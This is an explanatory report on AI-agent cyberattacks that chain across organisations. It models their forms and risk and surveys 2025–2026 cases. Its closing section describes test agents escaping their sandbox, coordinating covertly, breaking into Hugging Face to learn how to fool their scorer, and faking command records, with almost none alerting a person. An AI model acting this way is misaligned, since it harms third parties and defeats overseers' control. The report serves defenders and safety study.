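# Automated attacks that chain steps across several organisations: how they work, how they are modelled and how common they are

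## What counts as a multi-step attack across several organisations

A multi-step attack across several organisations is a computer attack that succeeds only through a series of linked actions and involves the systems, accounts or services of more than one organisation. Automated attacks on many organisations are much older than AI agents. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program, reached thousands of computers at universities, military sites and research facilities within a day, roughly a tenth of all the machines then on the internet. The worm followed fixed instructions, but software can now also examine the result of one action and decide what to try next, which used to require a person.

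### Steps, credentials and agents

A step is one action an attacker must complete, such as obtaining a password or entering a server. Steps are linked when one produces something the next one needs, very often a credential (a password, key or token that proves identity to a system). Credentials matter for attacks that cross company boundaries because a credential stolen from one company can give access to another. If a contractor's employee has a password for a client's network, a thief who steals it from the contractor can log in to the client's network as that employee.

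Single-step misuse is one harmful use of an AI system that needs no later step to succeed, such as writing a fraudulent email that asks for money. If the email instead asks for a password that the attacker plans to use to enter a server, it is the first step of a longer attack, even if the text is nearly the same and the AI system contributes no more.

An agent is an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools, over many steps. Some definitions are narrower. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, includes a five-level scale on which only the highest level, fully autonomous AI, is called an "agent", with a note that most AI agents are not fully autonomous. The broader sense is more useful for discussing attacks because it includes a model that runs commands on a network even if a person approves every command.

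### Serial chains, fan-outs and parallel campaigns

In a serial chain, the attacker uses what they gain from one organisation to reach the next. In an invented example, an intruder steals the password a heating contractor uses to log in to a hospital's network, logs in as the contractor, and copies patient records. The order is essential because this attack could not reach the hospital without the contractor's password.

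In a fan-out, attackers compromise one supplier and can then reach many of its customers. Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described an example in its report on the first half of 2026. Attackers compromised several popular open-source projects (freely shared code that other programmers build into their own products) and used them to spread software designed to steal login credentials. Credentials stolen from any victim could then be used to break into another organisation, starting a serial chain.

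A parallel campaign is one operation that attacks many organisations without using one victim to reach another. *Man Hires Swarm of AI Agents to Go on Epic Hacking Spree* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a criminal who used a swarm of agents against more than 100 companies. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that catalogues attackers' behaviour, records an earlier example. In September 2025, GTG-1002, an espionage group with a likely link to China, used Anthropic's AI coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government.

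Figures like 30 and 100 can make a parallel campaign look like a long chain. The two can be told apart by asking whether better security at one victim would have protected another. It would have in the hospital example, but it would not in a parallel campaign, although the attack on each victim may still take many steps. Real operations also mix the forms. For example, a group can attack fifty companies in parallel, get into one software supplier, and then use that access to attack the supplier's customers.

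### How defenders describe the stages of an intrusion

The two best-known vocabularies for an intrusion both predate AI agents. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, adapted the older one, the kill chain, from American military targeting doctrine. They worked at the defence company Lockheed Martin, and their concern was the patient intruder who works by hand over months or years, against whom defences built for viruses and worms did little. Their chain has seven stages, in a fixed order:

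1. Reconnaissance: choosing and studying a target.
2. Weaponization: preparing the harmful file.
3. Delivery: getting it to the target.
4. Exploitation: getting it to run.
5. Installation: securing a lasting foothold.
6. Command and control: opening a line back to the attacker.
7. Actions on objectives: doing what the attacker came to do.

An attacker has to get through all seven stages in order, so, as Hutchins and colleagues put it, "just one mitigation disrupts the chain". They even denied that attackers have any inherent advantage. Their reasoning is sound for a single intrusion along a single path, but weaker when the attacker has a second path, because blocking the first may only send the attacker to the other. Their seventh stage includes intruders who want the first machine only as a "hop point" to further systems, though they had in mind hops inside one network. In a serial chain,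 the hop leads into another organisation's network, where much of the sequence starts again.

The newer vocabulary, MITRE ATT&CK, is a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that MITRE began in 2013. It separates tactics (why an attacker does something) from techniques (how they do it). Its list for company networks now has 15 tactics: reconnaissance, resource development, initial access, execution, persistence, privilege escalation (gaining higher-level permissions), stealth, defense impairment, credential access, discovery, lateral movement (moving from system to system once inside), collection, command and control, exfiltration (taking data out) and impact. Studies from before April 2026 count 14, because MITRE split defense evasion into stealth and defense impairment that month (*Updates*, 2026).

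Unlike the stages of the kill chain, ATT&CK's tactics have no order, and an intrusion need not include them all. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that this is because attackers' goals change during an operation. An unordered set suits a long attack better than a fixed sequence does. But MITRE words the tactics for one defender looking at one network ("trying to get into your network", "trying to move through your environment"). No tactic represents crossing from one company into another, so the crossing appears in the second company's records as a new initial access.

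A list of techniques also reveals little about how an attacker combined them. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched 13,873 observed actions to ATT&CK. GTG-1002 got the highest possible risk score, but it had used only about as many techniques (30) as dozens of medium-risk accounts, and fewer than several low-risk accounts. The paper attributes the difference to the group's use of an agent to string the techniques together into one operation, which ATT&CK then had no entry for. The risk scale is Anthropic's own, and the sample contains only attackers whom Anthropic caught and could describe in detail, so the paper's percentages may not apply to attackers in general. GTG-1002 is still enough to show that two attackers with similar lists can pose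 very different dangers. The October release in MITRE's *Updates* (2026) has since added AI-focused techniques and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems.

### Three degrees of automation

At the lowest degree of automation, a person takes advice from an AI system and does the work. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), which adapts the levels used for self-driving cars, describes this as AI that helps with planning while humans execute. Help with writing malicious software is close to this level. It was the most common use among the banned accounts, sought by 560 of the 832, while Guru and colleagues found only 54 that used a model for lateral movement. The choice of tool is a poor guide to the degree of automation, since four in five of those accounts had misused Claude Code, which can act as an agent, and many of them used it to prepare files.

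At the middle degree, a person directs agents that carry out the steps. Within this degree, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) distinguishes a person who approves each action from one who sets limits beforehand, watches, and can stop the agents. Attackers seem to be moving from the first arrangement towards the second. Anthropic wrote that humans were still directing the operations in the extortion cases it reported in summer 2025, but were involved much less often in the GTG-1002 campaign. In that campaign, the AI did 80–90% of the work and people stepped in at critical decisions. By October 2026, *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) described hackers as "AI agent babysitters".

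At the highest degree of automation, agents act without direction, and people find out afterwards or never. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stated that nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system conducting an attack from end to end in the real world. It cited research in which such systems lost track of where they were in a long sequence or failed to recover from simple errors. In July, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents belonging to OpenAI coordinated a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face over several days. This category includes both attacks in which a criminal gives an agent a target and walks away, and attacks in which agents go after a target that no person chose. The steps can look identical to the victim, but there is an attacker to deter or arrest only in the first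 case.

The degree of autonomy doesn't measure a model's skill. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that need not follow from what a model can do. The same model can operate at all three degrees, even within one attack. Public reports often don't make the degree clear. In November 2026, the Swiss authorities announced their first confirmed attacks carried out "with the assistance of an AI agent" (NCSC, *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*), which could mean a closely supervised agent or one left almost alone.

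### What risk means here

Risk, in the sense that safety engineers use, combines the probability that harm occurs with how severe the harm is. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, carry this definition over to AI. For deliberate attacks it helps to split the probability in two, because how often people try and how often they succeed have different causes:

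risk = frequency × probability of success × harm

Frequency is the number of attempts in a given period, such as a year. The probability of success is the share of attempts that reach their goal, and harm is the average loss from a successful attempt. Risk is the product of the three, which is the expected loss for the period.

Chaining an attack across several organisations may change how often attacks are attempted, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm they do. Each added step lowers the probability of success because it can fail, while involving more organisations tends to increase harm because there are more possible victims. Chaining could make attempts more frequent, since credentials stolen in one attack can be used in others, or less frequent, since the work a long chain requires may deter attackers. Automation reduces that work, so a rise in frequency could be due to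 the use of agents rather than to chaining.

Analysts have to define success before they can put numbers into the formula. If the goal was the hospital, an intruder who robs the heating contractor but never gets into the hospital has failed, even though the contractor was harmed. Analysts also have to count the failures. On 24 November 2026, every attack by AI agents that the NCSC knew of in Switzerland had succeeded, but three days later *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (Constantin, 2026) reported five attacks, three of them on infrastructure operators, of which two had succeeded. The probabilities of the separate steps are also seldom independent, and Touzet and colleagues complain that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook this.

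### An invented case for later calculations

The following case is invented, as are all the numbers used in later calculations about it. The target is a medium-sized insurance company that depends on two outside firms. A software supplier makes the insurer's claims-handling program and sends updates that the insurer's computers install automatically. An IT service provider manages those computers remotely, using credentials that the insurer has issued to the provider's technicians.

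The supplier and the provider have no dealings with each other, but both rent the same login service from a fourth company. Staff at each firm must log in through it before they can reach their own work systems. The insurer uses a different login service.

The attacker wants the insurer's customer records, and the attack counts as a success only if the attacker copies them. The attacker can get to them through either the supplier or the provider. Each route is a serial chain of three steps: gaining access at the supplier or provider, using that organisation's position to enter the insurer's network, and reaching the records. A real attacker could also try the insurer directly, but the case excludes that route for simplicity.

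Because the two outside firms share a login service, a break-in at one gives some reason to expect a break-in at the other. The service is a possible common cause, meaning one event or weakness that makes several organisations fail together. An attacker who controlled it could pose as staff of both firms on the same day. A fan-out could also reach any of the firms' other customers.

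## How one attack comes to involve many organisations

In most of the well-documented campaigns where AI agents attacked many organisations, they attacked each one separately. A parallel campaign like this is the easiest form to automate, because the same work repeats at every victim and a failure at one does not delay the others. A fan-out or a serial chain requires access to a supplier or partner that other organisations already trust, which is harder to get. Each target of a parallel campaign can protect itself, whereas a supplier's customer may secure its own network and still let an attacker in by installing the supplier's next software update.

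### Parallel campaigns

The attacker starts with a list of targets and a method that should work on many of them. After breaking into an organisation, the attacker takes data and credentials, and uses the credentials to get into other systems there.

In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code in an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal threatened to publish stolen data unless the victims paid. According to Anthropic's later report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the break-ins began with compromised VPNs (services that let staff reach an office network from outside), and people directed the operation throughout. The usual defences against this kind of break-in are prompt updates to the VPN software and a second proof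 of identity at login, which each organisation would have had to apply for itself.

Anthropic's report mainly describes an espionage campaign by GTG-1002. The operators named a target, and their software set instances of Claude Code to work on several targets at once, with a separate record for each. Claude looked for a way in, collected credentials once inside, worked out which systems those credentials opened, and sorted the data by its value to an intelligence service. Anthropic confirmed break-ins at only a handful of the roughly 30 targets and did not explain what stopped the group at the others. The group appears to have later handed its access to other teams.

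Anthropic based its estimate that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work on the speed, volume and pattern of requests. Two timed examples show the split more clearly. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw and getting in, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes choosing what to take. In these examples, people supplied between about 1% and 14% of the working time. They still controlled how far each attack went, because it could not continue without their approval and they decided whether Claude could use stolen credentials to move further into a network. They also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes reported credentials that did not work or presented public information as a discovery.

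Outside security researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing so little evidence. In its report, Anthropic did not name the victims or include technical traces, such as network addresses or file fingerprints, that other defenders could use to look for the same group. Anthropic could also see only what passed through Claude, so any work the operators did elsewhere would make the human share larger than the estimate.

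The evidence for the PaperCut attacks is much fuller. PaperCut is software that schools and offices use to track and charge for printing. GreyNoise, a company that watches attackers through a network of sensors, published the attacker's addresses, file fingerprints and a timeline that is exact to the second in places:

- **27 August 2026:** PaperCut's maker published a warning about the flaws.
- **31 August, 14:44 (UTC):** A probably Russian-speaking attacker set up an empty workspace.
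- **31 August, 18:39:** The attacker got into a real server for the first time, in Australia.
- **31 August, 21:00:** The attacker had domain administrator rights there, which give control over an organisation's whole network.
- **1 September, 08:30:** Hundreds of agents began the main campaign. They entered 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour.
- **2 September, 15:45:** The agents entered the last of at least 440 servers, at 395 organisations that GreyNoise could identify, in 48 countries.

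The agents ran on a DeepSeek model inside Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. They took credentials from 280 of the 440 servers but gained domain administrator rights at only 12 organisations. They might have been able to do so at more, because the attacker did not follow up on every break-in straight away. Where the agents got full control, it took them between 5 and 144 minutes.

Flaws in the same program exposed all the victims, but this was still a parallel campaign because the attacker did not go through PaperCut's maker and the agents had to enter each server separately. Schools and other educational bodies accounted for 204 of the servers, which GreyNoise attributes to PaperCut's customer base rather than to any interest the attacker had in education.

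A person was closely involved in preparing the attack but much less involved once it was running. During development, the software paused for the attacker's permission to continue. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, based on the attacker's project files, describes user interruptions, analysis of failures and repeated waves of retries. The attacker gave the agents a list of 28 countries to avoid, but they did not fully follow it. GreyNoise counted 20 of the 440 servers in countries on the list, including nine in South Africa.

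Ordinary defences worked, or would have worked. *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (Markovic, 2026) reports that PaperCut's maker released emergency patches and urged customers to restrict access to the server from the public internet. In at least one case, a web application firewall (a filter in front of a website) stopped the agents. But defenders had little time, because the main campaign began five days after the warning.

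In a second case, reported in September 2026, an attacker used AI agents to steal more than 600,000 payment card records for only $25 a scan. The security company Gambit recovered the attacker's server and reconstructed the theft, and Constantin (2026) summarised its findings in *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan*. The attacker used three freely available agent programs. Strix scanned targets for weaknesses, Cairn carried out attacks from start to finish, and Hermes managed the campaign and did some of the hacking itself. Between 10 and 15 September, the attacker launched 105 attack projects and got into at least 27 companies, including a major US airline.

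The operator typed 1,951 prompts over the campaign, which Gambit estimates was only a few per target. A completed scan cost about $25 on average, and Gambit estimates that the whole campaign cost $12,000 to $18,000, or less than $670 for each company entered. On many of the sites, the attacker placed skimmers, pieces of code that copy card numbers as customers type them. When one American wine retailer redeployed its website to remove a skimmer, the attacker's software put it back every two minutes, so the retailer also had to shut the attacker out of the underlying system.

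All 600,000 records came from two of the companies. In November, SOCRadar's *AI Agents Breach Payment Processors* (2026) reported another theft by agents running Strix and Cairn, this time of 737,793 cards from three payment processors, which handle card payments for many shops. Those three break-ins yielded more cards than 27 break-ins elsewhere, so the number of organisations entered is a poor guide to the harm.

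### Fan-outs

An attacker who compromises a supplier gains something the supplier's customers already accept. This is usually either the supplier's software updates, as with the claims-software supplier in the invented insurance case, or its permission to log in, as with the IT service provider.

Attackers were using one company's software to reach many organisations long before they had AI agents. In June 2017, Russian military hackers hid the destructive malware NotPetya in updates to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread through the networks of multinational companies that did business in Ukraine. In 2020, Russian spies altered updates to Orion, a network-management product made by the American company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers received the altered software, but the spies broke into only about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. In 2021, criminals attacked through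 a remote-management tool made by Kaseya. According to The Record, a security news outlet, they first compromised 60 of Kaseya's direct customers and then around 1,500 businesses that those customers served.

These cases suggest that agents could make a difference in attacks that must be adapted to each victim. NotPetya and the Kaseya attackers' ransomware did much the same thing to every victim, which ordinary software can do at any scale. Spying on a company, however, takes judgement about what it has and where to look. The SolarWinds attackers had good reason to be selective, since every extra break-in raised the chance of discovery, but they also had openings into far more organisations than a team could explore by hand.

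Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes a fan-out in which agents did some of that exploring. The supplier was ConnectWise, which makes IT management software. Customers of its Cloud Backup service had given the service's application standing access to their Microsoft 365 environments, which hold their email and files. Microsoft attributes the attack to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state.

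Just before, over four days ending on 14 October, the group had tried to guess the passwords of 327 accounts at eight organisations. It failed more than 151,000 times, at up to 2,900 failures a minute, according to Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*. It never succeeded. Nearly 98% of the activity met a lockout, a routine defence that blocks an account after too many wrong passwords, according to Greig (2026), in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*.

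The next day, the group targeted ConnectWise. Credentials stolen from Cloud Backup let it sign in to customers' environments as the application itself, without a user's password, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. It attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 of these environments. Speed alone had achieved nothing against eight organisations with a basic defence, but it became dangerous once the group had a supplier's credentials.

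The figure of 2,250 counts attempts, and Microsoft did not disclose how many customers the attackers got into. It also cautioned that a successful sign-in does not prove they took any data. Microsoft wrote that most of the targeting in Storm-0940's wider campaign failed, but that the group gained lasting, privileged access at many organisations, in several cases within three hours of first targeting them.

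It is also unclear how much of the attack was automated. The agents ran on ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing (mock attacks that organisations commission to find their own weaknesses). Microsoft describes ARTEX as needing little human interaction, but it did not estimate the human share of this attack, as Anthropic did for GTG-1002. According to Kapko, Microsoft credits ARTEX with faster scanning, the password guessing and the abuse of applications at the customers. After signing in to some customers' environments, the agents went on to survey the organisation's accounts, change application credentials so that they could return, and alter privileged roles. People may still have stolen the ConnectWise credentials that made these steps possible.

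ConnectWise shut down several services on Saturday 17 October and told customers to keep their connections disabled. In a fan-out, a supplier can close the shared route for everyone at once, whereas no single decision could have protected all 395 PaperCut victims. But the shutdown could not undo changes the agents had already made inside a customer's environment. Customers can protect themselves beforehand by limiting what a supplier's application may do. An application that only needs to copy data for a backup should not be able to change who has administrator rights.

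The two compromises of LiteLLM in 2026 involved updates instead of logins. LiteLLM is an open-source tool that connects programs to many AI models. On 24 March, attackers published two malicious versions on the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public library from which computers often download code automatically. LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff, wrote in *Security Townhall Updates* that the versions were live for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. Either version could steal passwords, cloud keys and access tokens from any computer that installed it.

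SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) takes the number in its title from CloudSEK, a threat intelligence firm. CloudSEK obtained roughly 434,000 files that it believes the attackers captured, then worked out which organisations the files relate to, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. According to CPO Magazine, CloudSEK warned that the figures describe "reconstructed exposure" and do not prove that the attackers compromised every organisation listed. The list may also leave out some organisations that lost credentials, because some of the leaked credentials had nothing to identify their owner.

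SC Media's account does not suggest that AI agents ran the March attack. Most of the automation was on the victims' computers, which downloaded and installed the new versions without anyone checking them. Using fixed versions of the code that software depends on, instead of always installing the newest, was a simple precaution that prevented this. METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a notice from a Turkish university, passes on LiteLLM's statement that customers who ran its official packaged image were unaffected because the image used fixed versions.

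In October, attackers published another malicious version of LiteLLM, and this time it also reached the registries that hold LiteLLM's packaged images, according to *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026). Using the image therefore no longer protected users by itself, though staying on an older version still did. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the release stayed on PyPI for about two hours and that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. That figure is not a count of organisations, since one company's systems can download the same package many times.

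An organisation that waited a week to update PaperCut was too late, while one that waited a day to update LiteLLM avoided both malicious releases. Always updating immediately or always waiting would therefore have failed in one of the two cases. A better rule is to install fixes for known flaws immediately and wait a few days before installing other new versions, although attackers could exploit this by presenting a malicious release as an urgent fix.

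### Serial chains

Serial chains follow links that businesses routinely create: a contractor needs a login, a backup service needs permission to read files, and a program that publishes code needs a token that authorises it to do so. The organisation that grants the access can't protect the copy of the credential that its partner keeps. In 2013, thieves stole credentials from a refrigeration contractor that worked for the American retailer Target. They used them to enter Target's network and took about 40 million card numbers, although the contractor had nothing to do with card payments.

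The March attack on LiteLLM was a serial chain before it became a fan-out. It began at Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, a widely used program that scans other software for security flaws. Trend Micro, a security company, traced the early stages:

1. In late February, an intruder stole an access token from Aqua Security.
2. On 1 March, Aqua disclosed the theft and began replacing its credentials. It did not replace them all at the same moment, and it later acknowledged that the attackers may have seen some of the new ones.
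3. On 19 March, a group known as TeamPCP used access that still worked to compromise Trivy.
4. LiteLLM's build system, which assembles and tests each release, automatically installed the compromised Trivy.
5. On 24 March, the malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI and began collecting credentials from the people and companies that installed them.

Each time the attackers moved from one organisation to the next, they used access that somebody had granted for a sensible purpose. A security scanner has to read widely to do its job, and Trend Micro points out that this includes the places where secrets are kept. CloudSEK, quoted in Open Source For You, summed up the sequence as "one unrevoked token, three tools deep". If Aqua had cancelled every old credential before issuing new ones, the attackers would probably have lost their route into LiteLLM, and LiteLLM's users would have been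 safe without doing anything.

LiteLLM responded with a new release process that, according to its *Security Update* (2026), has isolated environments and stronger checks. The October attack started from the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents, which LiteLLM had accidentally published in a file in May. The company noticed and removed the file but, as Martin reported, did not revoke the key. An attacker used the key to get into the tool. By Wang's account, this led to the theft of three tokens for GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code, and then to the malicious release. About four and a half hours after uploading the release, the attacker was trying stolen credentials at Amazon's cloud service to see which AI models the victims' accounts could use.

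Speed mattered much more at the end of that chain than at the start. The key was not revoked for about five months, so a slow attacker could have used it as well as a fast one. Once the release was out, victims had only hours to find out which credentials had been stolen and revoke them. Revoking leaked credentials immediately and issuing short-lived ones both reduce the time in which a theft at one organisation can harm another.

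A large theft of credentials can start many chains, but somebody has to work out what each credential gives access to, which is a lot of tedious work when there are hundreds of thousands of captured files. Claude did this kind of sorting inside individual networks for GTG-1002, so agents could plausibly do it across thousands of organisations.

Campaigns that attack many organisations in parallel can also give an attacker the access needed to move from one organisation to another. GreyNoise counted 25 of the PaperCut servers at IT companies, print resellers and managed service providers (firms that run other companies' computers), and the agents took credentials from 17 of them. Some of these firms probably have access to their customers' networks. GreyNoise could not tell whether the attacker planned to use the stolen access or pass it on, so the number of affected organisations may rise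 above 395. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, agents crossed from one organisation to another without a criminal directing them.

### The cases compared

The figures most often quoted for these attacks count different things. The GTG-1002 figure counts targets, the PaperCut figure counts organisations the attackers entered, the ConnectWise figure counts customers where the group tried to sign in, and the figure for the March LiteLLM attack counts organisations whose credentials may have leaked. The LiteLLM figure is the largest, but it is the weakest evidence of how many organisations the attackers got into. The table therefore separates targets from confirmed entries.

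| Case | Form | Organisations targeted | Organisations entered | Human role | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion campaign, 2025 | Parallel | At least 17 | No separate count | Directed the operation throughout | Anthropic |
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Parallel | About 30 | A handful | Chose targets and approved key steps; 10–20% of the effort | Anthropic |
| PaperCut, 2026 | Parallel | No total | At least 395 | Prepared the attack with AI, then launched the agents | GreyNoise, Blackpoint Cyber |
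| Card theft, 2026 | Parallel | 105 attack projects in six days | At least 27 | A few prompts per target | Gambit, summarised by Constantin |
| ConnectWise, 2026 | Fan-out | Sign-ins attempted at more than 2,250 customers | Several; no count | No estimate; the tool needs little human input | Microsoft |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Serial chain, then fan-out | Anyone who installed the release; more than 2,500 possibly exposed | Aqua Security and LiteLLM; no count of users | No AI agents reported | LiteLLM, CloudSEK, Trend Micro |
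| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Fan-out, then attempts on users' cloud accounts | Anyone who installed the release; about 49,000 downloads | LiteLLM; no count of users | Unknown; attacker not identified | Wang for LiteLLM, Wiz |

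## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, organisation by organisation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it. The attack is the best-documented serial chain by AI agents, because both companies published technical accounts and OpenAI let outside researchers read the agents' own records.

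### The test

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. The test has 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in popular programs (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). In each task, an agent must use a specific vulnerability to break into a target program and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag.

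From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, some with budgets large enough to run for days. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work.

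Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents that could not solve a task rarely gave up, and many started looking for ways to cheat.

### The five organisations

The chain began in OpenAI's research environment. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and without internet access, but it let them all use Artifactory, a program that stores the packages of code other software needs. The agents discovered that they could leave notes for one another there, and used them to share what they had found. They also exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet.

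JFrog makes Artifactory, but there is no sign that the agents entered JFrog itself. OpenAI ran its own copy of the program, separate from JFrog's cloud service. JFrog was in a similar position to PaperCut's maker. The release notes for a later version of Artifactory credit OpenAI with reporting eight flaws (Willison, 2026, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*).

Modal rents out computing power. One of its customers had put an application online that let anyone run code without logging in. The agents took control of this application on 9 July and made it their main base outside OpenAI. Artifactory gave them only limited internet access, and Hugging Face rejected some requests that came directly from OpenAI's servers. From the customer's application, they could run programs, contact Hugging Face and pass the results back. Modal stated, consistent with OpenAI's account, that the agents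 stayed inside that customer's container (a sealed-off space for running programs) and affected neither its platform nor any other customer.

OpenAI has not named the fourth organisation, a storage service that it calls Organization 1. On 9 July the agents found one user's login details in a public archive of pasted text. They used that account until 13 July to store attack files and stolen credentials. OpenAI found no evidence that the agents got into the service itself. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had said in July that its models used exposed credentials for four accounts on four services other than Hugging Face.

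At Hugging Face, the agents started with customers' accounts and then broke into the company's own servers. On 10 July an agent found 14 working user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Early the next morning, it uploaded a dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to reveal some of the company's own credentials. About eleven and a half hours later, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In less than 13 more hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of linked servers).

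The agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face's users and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials for the company's VPN, cloud accounts and staff messaging system. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to be connected to ExploitGym or a similar test, CyberGym.

The agents moved back and forth between these organisations. They used Hugging Face's VPN credentials to connect the Modal customer's application to Hugging Face's internal network, which let them copy more data. On 13 July they used the account at the storage service to attack OpenAI's Artifactory, where they obtained administrator credentials. On 19 July, agents running on another unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used them to become administrators again. Agents also read 956 of OpenAI's stored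 secrets that day. OpenAI treats these attacks on its own systems as separate from the chain that led to Hugging Face.

Better security at the Modal customer might not have protected the next victim, unlike better security at the heating contractor in the hospital example. Requiring a login on the customer's application would have taken away the agents' most useful base, but they would still have had the leaked Hugging Face credentials and their route through Artifactory. Only containing the agents at OpenAI would clearly have protected everyone else.

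### How large the attack was

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its account at length. The record begins two days before the break-in because it includes the agents' earlier work on the Modal customer's application. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Most of the actions failed (Fortune, 2026).

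That total covers only what Hugging Face could recover. Its investigators worked mainly from logs retrieved from the Modal customer's application, which they matched with Hugging Face's own logs, so they could have missed actions that agents took by other routes.

Two staff members from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to count the agents involved. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. A few acted as coordinators and assigned work to the others. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part.

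The attack slowed at around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, shut down at the same moment. METR does not know why but suspects that some outside process ended them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. The agents might have done considerably more if the coordinators had kept running through the weekend.

### Why the agents attacked

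An AI agent's motive can only mean what its actions and written reasoning suggest. Hugging Face had only the actions, and inferred from them that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI also described them as looking for solutions. METR could read the agents' reasoning, and concluded that most of them were instead looking for information about how the test was scored.

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the research paper on ExploitGym, and took it to mean that an automated scorer would check whether they had obtained the flag in the intended way. They hoped that Hugging Face held records of other test runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked and how to fool it. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could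 have cheated their way to a perfect score without the attack, by submitting the flags they already had.

METR examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour for new arrivals. Of these, 97 were interested in information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60% of the agents and finding solutions or records for about 30%. Hugging Face's explanation therefore fits a substantial minority of them. Neither motive involves money, espionage or a wish to do damage.

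The agents often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face's systems. Another decided not to take part because the activity was malicious. METR's search found only three to six cases where an agent considered alerting a person, and none of them did.

METR's evidence on motive is the best available, but it has weaknesses. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, supplied all the data and could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR wrote that, except where noted, the report lost nothing important to its conclusions. The researchers had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, most far too long to read in full. They gave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR caught these agents making errors and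 could not rule out that some of their analysis was deliberately misleading. It had no time to check the motive labels carefully. About 7% of the transcripts also contained faked records of commands, because the agents under investigation had been practising ways to deceive the scorer, although every case METR found was a small and obvious test.

### The warnings and the delay

OpenAI had signs of trouble about six weeks before the break-in:

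- **12 May:** An agent posted the first request for help on OpenAI's Artifactory.
- **26 May:** Agents reached the internet through Artifactory. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
- **5 July:** After Artifactory crashed under the agents' activity, a second alert led responders to discover that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took it offline and rebuilt it.
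- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its cyber tests.
- **8 July:** Agents reached the internet again and set up new message boards.
- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing who was behind it.
- **19 July:** An alert about agents inside OpenAI's own systems led the company to start stopping the tests.
- **20 July:** OpenAI and Hugging Face realised that they were investigating the same incident.

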